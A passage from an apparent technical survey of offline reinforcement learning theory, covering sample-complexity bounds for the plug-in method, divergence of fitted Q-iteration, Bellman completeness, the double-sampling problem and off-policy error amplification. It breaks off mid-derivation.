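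For any one pair, the estimated average of $V^*$ at the next state is a mean of $n$ independent numbers in that range. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that such a mean strays far from its expectation. Adding up the failure probabilities of all $SA$ pairs (a union bound) gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2SA/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Getting from $e$ to the return costs two more factors of the horizon. Mistakes in the transitions accumulate over the steps ahead, so $\widehat Q^*$ can be wrong by $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. The policy then acts on these wrong values at every step, losing up to twice that amount each time, and those losses accumulate as well:

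$$V^*-V^{\pi_D}\le\frac{2\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2SA/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, this requires a number of samples per pair proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2)$. Raising $\gamma$ from $0.9$ to $0.99$ would multiply this number by about a million. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the same general approach, first applying a theorem that bounds the policy's loss in terms of the model's error and then Hoeffding's inequality.

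The three-part split can save one factor. For a policy fixed in advance, the evaluation error involves only the range of the values and one accumulation over the horizon. But $\pi_D$ depends on the data. A crude fix is to require accurate evaluation of all $A^S$ deterministic policies at once, which adds $S\log A$ to the logarithm. The total number of tuples needed then grows like $S^2A$, as Agarwal and colleagues note. The model has the same number of transition probabilities, so this argument guarantees a good policy only when there is enough data to estimate the whole model.

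### Removing the excess

*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) uses variances to reduce the error bound by half a power of the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of next-state values, so it allows for variation across the full range at every step. The variance of the whole return is a discounted sum of the per-step variances, and it cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Spread over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, this gives a typical per-step variance of at most about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, therefore lowers the bound on the error in $\widehat Q^*$ from order $(1-\gamma)^{-2}/\sqrt n$ to order $(1-\gamma)^{-1.5}/\sqrt n$.

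This result concerns the estimate of $Q^*$, and acting greedily on that estimate could still multiply the error by another factor of the horizon. Azar, Munos and Kappen avoided this extra factor in 2013, but only for datasets of at least about $S^2A$ tuples. Agarwal and colleagues removed this restriction in 2020, showing that the plug-in policy can be nearly optimal even when the dataset is far too small to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. Planning only requires accurate averages of the value function over next states, one for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs.

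Their proof still required at least about $SA/(1-\gamma)^2$ tuples. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, lowered this to about $SA/(1-\gamma)$, below which no method can reliably beat a random guess. But they had to modify the method, either by adding small random amounts to the rewards, which separates the best empirical policy from the others, or by planning conservatively. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, covered the same range with the unmodified plug-in method, but with larger logarithmic factors.

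All five results below need about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples per pair, times the logarithmic factor shown.

| Result | What it covers | Largest $\varepsilon$ | Logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, 2012 | Estimate of $Q^*$ | $1$ | $\log(SA/\delta)$ |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2020 | Plug-in policy | $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ | $\log\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\delta}$ |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | Plug-in policy with perturbed rewards | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $\log\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon\delta}$ |
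| Zurek and Chen, 2024 | Plug-in policy | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $\log^3\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon\delta}$ |
| Zurek and Chen, 2026 | Plug-in policy | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | $\log(SA/\delta)$ |

### The 2026 bound

In 2026 Zurek and Chen proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the plug-in policy satisfies

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_D}(s)\le 37\sqrt{\frac{\log(16SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3n}}\qquad\text{for every state }s.$$

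The assumptions are the same as for the simple bound, including known rewards. The planner can be approximate, because the bound covers every policy whose value in the empirical MDP is within $1/((1-\gamma)n)$ of the best there. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if the rewards are random and unknown, learning their means takes about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples per state-action pair, which is smaller than the main requirement by a factor of the horizon.

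The difficulty in the proof is that $\widehat V^*$ depends on the sample. For a pair $(s,a)$, one has to limit the error

$$\sum_{s'}\big(\widehat T(s,a,s')-T(s,a,s')\big)\widehat V^*(s').$$

Bernstein's inequality would do this if $\widehat V^*$ were independent of the next states recorded for $(s,a)$, but the learner computed $\widehat V^*$ from those same records.

Agarwal and colleagues removed the dependence by fixing the value of state $s$ at a number $u$ and recomputing the values of all the other states, which uses no data from $s$. The inequality then applies for any $u$ chosen in advance. The correct choice is $\widehat V^*(s)$, which depends on the data, so they applied the inequality at about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ evenly spaced candidates and used the one nearest to it. The union bound over the candidates puts the horizon inside the logarithm in their bound.

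Zurek and Chen replace the long list of candidates with two, a technique they call Bellman residual bracketing. Write $V^{(u)}$ for the values after freezing $s$ at $u$, and define the residual

$$\phi(u)=\frac{u-r(s,a)}{\gamma}-\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V^{(u)}(s').$$

$\phi(u)$ measures how far $u$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation for $(s,a)$ under the true transitions. Let $\widehat\phi(u)$ be the same quantity under the estimated transitions. Both increase strictly with $u$. If the empirical policy takes $a$ in $s$, then $\widehat\phi$ is zero at $\hat u=\widehat V^*(s)$, and $\phi(\hat u)$ is the error we need to bound.

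We choose two values $u_-$ and $u_+$ without using the data from $(s,a)$, far enough apart that $\widehat\phi$ is very probably negative at $u_-$ and positive at $u_+$. The zero $\hat u$ of $\widehat\phi$ then lies between them. Since $\phi$ is increasing, $\phi(\hat u)$ lies between $\phi(u_-)$ and $\phi(u_+)$, whose sizes we control. If the empirical policy does not take $a$ in $s$, deleting that action leaves $\widehat V^*$ unchanged, so $\widehat V^*$ does not depend on the action's data.

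### How much better could any method do?

Zurek and Chen also prove a lower bound for every learner whose sample sizes do not depend on the outcomes. They call such sampling non-adaptive. Drawing an offline dataset from $\mu$ is non-adaptive because the outcome of one action does not affect which state-action pairs are drawn next.

Their hard problems have one dead-end state with no reward and $S-1$ states that give a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays. Actions differ only in the probability of staying. For $\gamma=0.9$ and a difficulty setting of $\varepsilon=1$, one known action in each rewarding state keeps the agent there with probability 0.905 (a value of about 5.39). The other actions do so with probability 0.90 (about 5.26), except for a single hidden action in one state, which has probability 0.91 (about 5.52). The learner has to find the hidden action among $(S-1)(A-1)$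 possibilities, which takes many samples because the probabilities differ so little.

The lower bound has the same dependence on $S$, $A$, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ as the upper bound, and nearly the same logarithm. Together, the bounds determine, up to a constant factor, the minimax rate, which is the best guarantee any method can give for the hardest MDP. Azar, Munos and Kappen published a lower bound of this form in 2013, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in its proof. For example, Azar, Munos and Kappen assumed that an estimate for one pair could ignore the samples from other pairs, but a shared parameter in their test problems made those samples informative.

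The upper and lower bounds on the number of tuples needed differ by a constant factor of nearly 100 million, ignoring a small difference between their logarithms. For a guaranteed loss of at most $x$, the upper bound is $37^2=1{,}369$ times $SA\log(16SA/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^3x^2)$, and the lower bound is about $1/70{,}000$ of the corresponding expression. The theorem therefore shows how the required number of tuples scales but gives little idea of its size.

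For the average reward per step, the discounted bound is the wrong tool. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it in those units, it still grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Zurek and Chen prove a separate bound for this case,

$$54\sqrt{\frac{D\log(24S^3A/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $D$ is the diameter: the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, using the fastest policy. On the grid $D$ is 6, because reaching the eleventh state from the left-hand column takes two moves and then four attempts on average. The average-reward bound stays finite, but with $\delta=0.05$ it falls below 1, the largest possible reward per step, only when $n$ exceeds about 258,000.

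### From $n$ samples per pair to $N$ random tuples

In a dataset of $N$ independent draws from $\mu$, the number of tuples for a pair $(s,a)$ is binomial with mean $N\mu(s,a)$. The pair is missing with probability $(1-\mu(s,a))^N$. On the grid with 4,400 tuples and uniform $\mu$, each pair has 100 tuples on average, and a missing pair is practically impossible. If one pair had $\mu(s,a)=0.001$ instead, it would have 4.4 tuples on average and be missing from about 1.2% of datasets.

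Write $\mu_{\min}$ for the smallest value of $\mu(s,a)$. A standard tail bound for the binomial distribution (Chernoff's) limits the probability that a given pair has at most half its expected count to $e^{-N\mu_{\min}/8}$. So if

$$N\ge\frac{8\log(SA/\delta)}{\mu_{\min}},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every pair has at least $N\mu_{\min}/2$ tuples. Given the counts, the recorded next states are still independent draws from the right distributions. We can keep equally many for each pair, discard the rest and apply Zurek and Chen's bound. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

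$$V^*-V^{\pi_D}\le37\sqrt{\frac{2\log(16SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\mu_{\min}N}}.$$

The factor of 2 comes from the cautious allowance for low counts and becomes unnecessary as $N$ grows. The factor $\mu_{\min}$ remains. If one pair is ten times rarer than before, the guarantee needs ten times as much data, however well the dataset covers everything else. This holds even if the rare action is a bad one, because a single lucky outcome can persuade the plug-in method to take it. The $1/\sqrt N$ in this bound is the rate that Rashidinejad and colleagues describe as usual when the data cover all states and actions. (Guarantees that ignore pairs which good policies avoid require a different algorithm.)

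The finite-data error is an average over datasets, whereas these bounds hold with high probability. The simplest conversion uses the fact that no loss exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the loss is at most $\eta$ with probability $1-\delta$, its mean is at most $\eta+\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

We can do better, because the plug-in policy does not depend on $\delta$ and the bound holds for every $\delta$. With $n$ samples per pair, it limits the probability of exceeding each possible level of loss. Adding up these probabilities over all levels, that is, integrating the tail, gives

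$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[V^*-V^{\pi_D}\big]\le37\sqrt{\frac{\log(16SA)+1.1}{(1-\gamma)^3n}}.$$

This is the same as setting $\delta$ to about one third in the original bound. When the counts are random, datasets in which some state-action pair is too rare add at most $SA\,e^{-N\mu_{\min}/8}/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound, which shrinks exponentially in $N$.

### Why the grid needs so few samples

For a problem the size of the grid ($S=11$, $A=4$), with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, Zurek and Chen's bound is about $3{,}616/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of samples per state-action pair. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds about 131,000. On the grid itself, a policy starting from the centre can lose at most 1.793, and the bound drops below that only when $n$ reaches about 4.1 million.

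Direct calculation, however, shows that at this discount factor the learner goes right from the centre only if more than 35.6% of the recorded attempts at the middle exit succeeded, when the true rate is 25%. (A corner exit would need more than 61%.) With 100 samples per pair, the learner goes right in about 0.9% of datasets. In the rest, its policy is exactly optimal from the centre.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the constant. On this small problem, the simple three-factor bound becomes informative at about 121,000 samples per pair, slightly before the optimal bound. The blunt bound that covers all $4^{11}$ policies needs only about 3,500. The optimal bound needs fewer samples than the blunt one only at long horizons. At $\gamma=0.999$, Zurek and Chen's optimal bound becomes informative at about 13 million samples per pair, and the blunt bound at about 43 million.

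The other part arises because a worst-case bound must hold for the hardest MDP at each sample size, and the hardest MDP changes with $n$. Suppose we can vary the success rate at the exits. If it is just below 35.6%, right is only slightly worse than left, so the learner often chooses wrongly but loses little. As the rate falls further, a wrong choice loses more but becomes rarer. The expected loss is greatest when the rate's distance from 35.6% is comparable to the sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The greatest expected loss therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ too.

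At a fixed success rate of 25%, the distance stays the same while the sampling error shrinks, so the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially.

| Samples per pair | Chance of going right, 25% success rate | Expected loss, 25% success rate | Expected loss, hardest success rate | Bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.0035 | 0.027 | 324 |
| 200 | 0.035% | 0.00013 | 0.019 | 229 |
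| 10,000 | below $10^{-100}$ | below $10^{-100}$ | 0.0025 | 32 |

At 100 samples, the fixed margin explains only a factor of about eight. Most of the gap to 324 comes from the large constant and from MDPs harder than any version of the grid, where values range up to 10 and every transition is random. As $n$ grows, the margin comes to explain most of the gap.

Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this exponential decline occurs in every finite MDP with full support. A short version of the argument uses the inequalities above. With $n$ samples per pair, the plug-in policy can be suboptimal only if $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ reaches $\Delta/2$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

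$$2SA\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\gamma)^4\Delta^2}{2\gamma^2}\,n\right).$$

The exponential rate is consistent with the $1/\sqrt n$ lower bound because it applies to a fixed MDP as $n$ grows, whereas the lower bound allows a different MDP, with a smaller $\Delta$, for each $n$.

It also does not predict the figure of 100. On the grid, the short argument guarantees a failure probability below 5% only once there are about 4.5 million samples per pair. Hu and colleagues' own theorem, derived from a more general result about linear value functions, starts to apply at about $5\times10^{18}$ tuples. Its exponent also contains $\mu_{\min}^2$, whereas the binomial counts would give only $\mu_{\min}$. These theorems give the right shape of the learning curve for a fixed finite MDP, but finding where the steep part begins requires calculating or simulating the particular problem. *On Gap-dependent Bounds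 for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds that both depend on the margin but differ in how they depend on the horizon.

With continuously many states, the best action's lead can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there may be no smallest margin. Hu and colleagues instead assume that, under any policy, the share of visited states with a positive margin below $x$ is at most proportional to $x^\alpha$. If the value estimates also converge at the rate $1/\sqrt N$, the expected loss shrinks like $N^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$. They argue that $\alpha=1$ is typical of continuous problems, which gives a rate of $1/N$.

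They tested this with fitted Q-iteration on a simulated problem with two-dimensional states and a linear function class that fits it exactly. They ran it 70 times at each of five dataset sizes from 64 to 512 tuples. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell with a slope of −0.96, close to the −1 implied by a $1/N$ rate and much steeper than the −0.5 of the standard analysis.

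## What can stay wrong when the data never run out?

The plug-in method's errors vanish as the data grow because it estimates each state-action pair from that pair's own records. When there are too many states for that, the learner fits a function from a restricted class $\mathcal{F}$, and some of the resulting errors remain however much data it has.

The most obvious cause of error that remains with unlimited data is a function class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains no good approximation to $Q^*$. Theorists often rule this out by assuming realizability, which means that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the true value function. This is $Q^*$ when the aim is to find the best policy, or $Q^\pi$ when the aim is to evaluate a given policy $\pi$. Under realizability, least squares with unlimited data finds the true function in ordinary regression, but fitted Q-iteration can still miss it.

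### Moving away from the right answer

Jiang and Xie cite a two-state example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The function class has a single weight $w$ and gives state 1 the value $w$ and state 2 the value $2w$. Setting $w=0$ gives the true values, so realizability holds.

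Let $p$ be the share of the data that comes from state 1. Both states lead to state 2, whose current estimate is $2w$, so every regression target is $2\gamma w$. The next weight $u$ minimises

$$p\,(u-2\gamma w)^2+(1-p)\,(2u-2\gamma w)^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u=\gamma\,\frac{4-2p}{4-3p}\,w.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, the multiplier is below 1 only if $p<1/3$. At $p=1/2$ it is 1.08, so a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after 100 iterations. This happens even though the data are unlimited, the regressions are exact, and $\mu$ gives both states positive probability.

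In the example so far, a weight that starts at exactly zero would stay there, and each state has only one action, so the policy cannot be wrong. A small change removes both limitations. State 1 now gives a reward of −0.8 and state 2 a reward of 0.2, so the true values are 1 and 2, and the weight $w=1$ fits them exactly. State 1 also has a second action, "quit", which ends the task with no reward and has its own weight in the class. The best policy from state 1 is to carry on, for a return of 1.

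The multiplier, $m$, now applies to the distance from the true weight, so a weight that starts at zero is $1-m^k$ after $k$ iterations. Let $p$ be the share of state 1 among the tuples that do not involve quitting. At $p=1/2$ the weight is −0.08 after one iteration and keeps falling. At every iteration, carrying on therefore looks worse than quitting, and the asymptotic bias is 1, which is all of the available return. At $p=0.2$ the multiplier is about 0.953, the weight rises towards 1, and the asymptotic bias is zero.

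Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace this instability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest difference between two functions, whereas least squares minimises an average of squared differences weighted by the data. In the original example with $p=1/2$ and $w=1$, the estimates are 1 and 2. The Bellman operator turns both into 1.8, which reduces the largest error from 2 to 1.8. But the fitted function must double from state 1 to state 2, so it can't match two equal values. The least-squares fit is 1.08 and 2.16, which raises the largest error to 2.16, above where it started.

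### Bellman completeness

The regression did damage because the pair (1.8, 1.8) lies outside the class. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that

$$\mathcal{B}f\in\mathcal{F}\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal{F}.$$

With unlimited data and full support, each regression then reproduces the output of the Bellman operator exactly, so fitted Q-iteration becomes value iteration and converges to $Q^*$.

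Adding functions to a class can make it incomplete. In the original two-state example, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, because the Bellman operator maps zero to zero. Adding all multiples of (1, 2) makes the class incomplete, and adding every other function of the two states makes it complete again. Realizability holds throughout, and *A Tutorial* (2025) points out that adding functions can never destroy it. In supervised learning, a richer class is the usual remedy for a poor fit, but here it can make a convergent algorithm diverge.

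Adding the missing functions to an incomplete class may not complete it, because each added function has its own Bellman image, which may also be missing. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, warn that repeated additions can make the class exceedingly large. A large class needs more data to fit.

In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state-action pair. Applying the Bellman operator to any function therefore gives a function that is linear in the same features, so the class of linear functions is complete. A weaker condition is that every policy's value function is linear in the features. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that this weaker condition does not imply completeness, but that a minor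 modification of the MDP restores it.

In other tasks, completeness is an assumption that one can rarely verify in advance for a given class and MDP, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. An approximate version allows Bellman images to lie slightly outside the class. The largest distance from a Bellman image to the class is the inherent Bellman error. In Duan and colleagues' guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, this error is the term that remains as the number of samples goes to infinity.

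### Minimising the Bellman residual

The divergence above came from repeated fitting, which suggests trying a method without iterations. Since $Q^*$ is the only function that equals its own Bellman image, one option is to search $\mathcal{F}$ for the function with the smallest mean squared Bellman residual, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-\mathcal{B}f)^2]$.

The obstacle is that $(\mathcal{B}f)(s,a)$ is an average over next states, while each tuple contains only one. Write $y_f=r+\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')$ for the target computed from that one next state. Using it in place of the average gives a different loss:

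$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a)-y_f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f-\mathcal{B}f)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_f\mid s,a)\big].$$

In ordinary regression, noise in the labels adds a similar variance term, but it is the same for every candidate function, so it does not affect which one minimises the loss. Here the targets depend on $f$, so the variance does too, and minimising the naive loss favours functions whose values differ little between possible next states.

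This can change the policy even if the class contains every function. Suppose the agent starts in state A with two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 0.25 and ends the task. "Risky" gives no reward and leads to state B with probability 0.25 and to state C with probability 0.75. B gives a reward of 1, C gives 0, and both end the task. With $\gamma=0.9$, risky is worth $0.9\times0.25=0.225$, so safe is better.

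Let the data fall equally on the four state-action pairs, and let $b$ and $c$ be the estimated values of B and C. Once the values of the two actions in A are chosen as well as possible, the naive loss is

$$\tfrac14\big[(b-1)^2+c^2+0.152\,(b-c)^2\big].$$

The last term is the variance. The loss is 0.038 at the true values, $b=1$ and $c=0$. It falls as $b$ and $c$ move closer together, reaching its minimum of 0.029 at $b\approx0.884$ and $c\approx0.116$. The estimated value of risky is then 0.277 instead of 0.225, so the learner chooses risky. The learner's asymptotic bias is 0.025, although the class is complete and $\mu$ has full support.

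A second, independent next state for each tuple would solve the problem, which is why the literature calls it the double-sampling problem. Half the squared difference between the two next-state values is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and Duan and colleagues subtract it to get an unbiased estimate of the residual. But an offline learner can't draw a second next state, because that requires a simulator or a system that can return to an earlier state.

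In a small MDP the dataset provides second samples because every state-action pair eventually recurs, but in a large one most pairs never do. Duan and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the excess squared residual of any method that uses single samples can be of order $\min\{1,\sqrt{S}/n\}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $n$ the number of samples. This holds even if the class contains only two functions. With a trillion states, the guarantee can be worthless until there are around a million samples. For any fixed $S$ the bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the data contain enough information in the limit, and the bias of 0.025 above comes from the naive loss.

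Antos, Szepesvári and Munos proposed a correction in 2008 that works with single samples. It introduces a helper class $\mathcal{G}$ and subtracts the smallest loss that any function in it achieves on the same targets:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a)-y_f)^2\big]-\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\mathbb{E}\big[(g(s,a)-y_f)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

The best possible predictor of $y_f$ is $\mathcal{B}f$, and its loss equals the unwanted variance. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains $\mathcal{B}f$, the two variances cancel. In the example, this removes the term $0.152(b-c)^2$ and leaves $(b-1)^2+c^2$, which is minimized at the true values.

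The correction still requires the helper class $\mathcal{G}$ to contain the Bellman image of every function in $\mathcal{F}$. If $\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{F}$, this is Bellman completeness again. A separate helper class is easier to provide because it does not have to contain the Bellman images of its own members. If $\mathcal{G}$ is too small, the correction subtracts too much for some functions in $\mathcal{F}$ and makes them look better than they are.

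### Where the data came from

If the class does not contain the true value function, the limit depends on $\mu$ even in a task with a single decision. Suppose a drug improves the outcome by 3 points for patients with an infection and worsens it by 1 point for everyone else. Withholding it changes nothing. Each function in the class ignores infection and assigns one value to "drug" and one to "no drug". The learned policy will serve a clinic where 40% of patients have an infection, so the best policy, which treats only those patients, gains 1.2 points per patient on average.

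If half of the recorded drug treatments went to infected patients, the estimated value of the drug is $0.5\times3-0.5\times1=1$. The learner then treats everyone and gains 0.6, while the best policy gains 1.2, so its asymptotic bias is 0.6. If only a tenth of the recorded treatments went to infected patients, the estimate is −0.6, the learner treats nobody, and the bias is 1.2. Both datasets can have full support, and a million more records of the same kind would change neither policy. The asymptotic bias therefore depends on how people collected the data.

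In this example, no policy that ignores infection gains more than 0.6. With the second dataset, half of the bias therefore comes from the policy class and half from converging to the worse of its two policies.

In longer tasks, the effect of $\mu$ can be much larger than the misfit that causes it. Kolter's *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* gives a two-state example in which either state is equally likely to come next. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The function class has one weight, $w$, and gives the states the values $w$ and $(1.05+\epsilon)w$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, setting $w=1$ gives the exact value for the first state and an error of only 0.001 for the second.

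Kolter studies the solution of the projected Bellman equation, which a further refit leaves unchanged. If a share $p$ of the data comes from the first state, its weight is

$$w=\frac{0.037048-0.051798\,p}{0.037579-0.052824\,p}.$$

The denominator is zero at $p\approx0.711$, and near that point the solution can be as wrong as one likes.

| Share of data from state 1 | Estimated values (true: 1 and 1.05) | Error relative to the best in the class |
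|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.998 and 1.049 | 2.5 times |
| 0.70 | 1.311 and 1.378 | 700 times |
| 0.71 | 3.676 and 3.863 | 6,100 times |
| 0.72 | 0.543 and 0.570 | 1,000 times |
| 0.90 | 0.961 and 1.010 | 130 times |

The last column gives root-mean-square errors weighted by the data. In the long run, the process visits the first state half the time, so a share of 0.5 makes the data on-policy. For on-policy data, Kolter cites a bound of $1/(1-\gamma)$ on the amplification, which is 100 here. Kolter proves a similar but looser bound for a set of other distributions, under which averaging over next states and then refitting never increases the data-weighted size of a function in the class. Outside that set, the amplification can be unlimited. At $p=0.712$ both estimates are below −5, so a learner that could quit for a return of 0 would do so and give up a return of about 1.

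### How much amplification is unavoidable?

Kolter's example concerns one method, and a better method might amplify the approximation error less with the same data. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, look for the smallest amplification any method can guarantee with unlimited data. They estimate the value of a fixed policy using linear functions of given features. Their approximation factor is the error of the learned function divided by the error of the best function in the class. For ordinary regression, the factor is 1.

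For the solution of the projected Bellman equation, they prove that the factor in the data-weighted norm is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\Big(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert\Pi_\mu P\rVert_\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how far the equation is from having no unique solution. With one weight, $\sigma$ is the absolute value of the denominator in Kolter's formula, divided by the average squared feature. $P$ averages a function over next states, $\Pi_\mu$ is the least-squares fit, and $\lVert\Pi_\mu P\rVert_\mu$ is the most that applying $P$ and then $\Pi_\mu$ can enlarge a function. This norm is large if states that are common in the data often lead to states that are rare there. In Kolter's example with $p=0.7$, the bound is large only because $\sigma$ is so small, about 0.0006. The bound is about 1,850, while the actual factor is 700.

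Whether another method could do better depends on what the learner can observe. If $\mu$ has full support and the learner can tell the states apart, the optimal factor is 1. With unlimited data, the learner can compute the true value function by the plug-in method and then pick the closest function in its class. Under the dataset model of François-Lavet and colleagues, the algorithm therefore causes all of the amplification in the table above.

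If the learner sees only features and several states share the same ones, some amplification is unavoidable. For the largest error over all states, the best guaranteed factor is essentially $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 for $\gamma=0.9$. Amortila and colleagues achieve it by treating each distinct set of features as a state and applying the plug-in method. For the data-weighted error, no finite factor holds for every task, even when $\mu$ has full support. If $\mu$ leaves some states out, the factor can be infinite in both norms.

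A factor of 1 helps little in a large task, because reaching it takes enough data to count every state, and people use fitted methods when they don't have that much data. The limit of the fitted method is therefore a better guide than the limit of the best conceivable method to the error that will persist at any realistic sample size.

### Penalties and weights

A common response to unstable estimates is to penalise large weights. Manek and Kolter show in *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning* that this can increase the error. With one weight, the penalty adds a positive number $\eta$ to the denominator of the solution. In Kolter's example at $p=0.9$, the denominator is about −0.00996, so a penalty of $\eta=0.005$ moves it towards zero and doubles the weight from 0.96 to 1.93. A penalty of about 0.00996 makes the denominator zero and the solution infinite. They also construct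 a three-state task and a data distribution for which no penalty beats predicting zero everywhere. In a nine-state task with a neural network, small penalties again increased the error.

Reweighting the tuples addresses the cause more directly. Van der Laan and Kallus weight each tuple in the regression by the ratio of how often the policy under evaluation would visit its state-action pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. The policy's Bellman operator shrinks distances when they are averaged using these visit frequencies, so the mismatch disappears. With their default setting, each iteration multiplies the distance to the solution by at most $\sqrt\gamma$, and the solution's error is at most $1/(1-\sqrt\gamma)$ times the smallest error in the class, or about 19 times for $\gamma=0.9$. They don't need to assume completeness.

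In the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, a policy starts in state 1 half the time, leaves it immediately and never returns. The weighting reduces the effective share of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.05, which is below the threshold of 1/3. The multiplier falls from 1.08 to 0.91.

In practice the learner has to estimate the weights. Van der Laan and Kallus tested this on a simulated pole-balancing task with 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each. Weighting reduced the mean error in the policy's estimated value from 6.0 to 5.1 and helped in 44 of the 50 datasets. The gain is much smaller than in the two-state example, perhaps because unweighted fitting did not fail badly on this task. The theory also requires a convex class, which excludes ordinary neural networks, and it only covers evaluating a given policy. A learner looking for the best policy does not know in advance which policy's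 visit frequencies to use.

One can also aim for calibration, which is a weaker goal than accuracy. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, require only that among states with similar predicted values, the average Bellman target matches the prediction. They adjust the finished predictions with a one-dimensional regression, and their guarantee needs neither realizability nor completeness. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) also gives calibration guarantees without assuming completeness. However, a prediction that is the same for every state can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between actions that lead to different states.

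## What do the bounds look like when values are fitted by a function class?

With a finite dataset, every regression has sampling error in addition to the errors that would remain with unlimited data. The standard way to turn these errors into a bound on the return is to bound the regression error on the data, add up the errors along a policy's own path, and correct for the difference between that path and the data.

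### From regression error to return

We start with a fixed policy $\pi$ whose value we want to estimate. Write $f(s,\pi)$ for the average of $f(s,a)$ over the actions $\pi$ takes in $s$, and define the policy's own Bellman operator by

$$(\mathcal{B}^\pi f)(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma f(s',\pi)\big).$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that values lie between 0 and $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose also that $\mathcal{F}$ is finite and complete for $\mathcal{B}^\pi$. The corrected residual method from the previous section, with $\mathcal{F}$ as its own helper class, then returns a function $f$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

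$$\lVert f-\mathcal{B}^\pi f\rVert_\mu\lesssim V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $\lVert g\rVert_\mu$ is the root-mean-square size of $g$ over the data distribution, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The logarithm comes from a union bound over the functions in the class.

The $1/\sqrt N$ rate takes some care to obtain. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) gives a rate of $N^{-1/4}$ for a related method, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) reaches $1/\sqrt N$ with Bernstein's inequality. If a candidate function is close to the best one, the two have similar losses on every tuple, so the difference between their losses has a small variance and a small sample is enough to estimate it.

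The next step uses an identity that holds for every function $f$, however badly it fits. Follow $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$, and at each step $t$ record the mismatch $f(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$. Multiply it by $\gamma^t$ and add up all the steps. Every value of $f$ after the first cancels, leaving $f(s_0,a_0)$ minus the discounted sum of rewards. Taking expectations gives the telescoping lemma:

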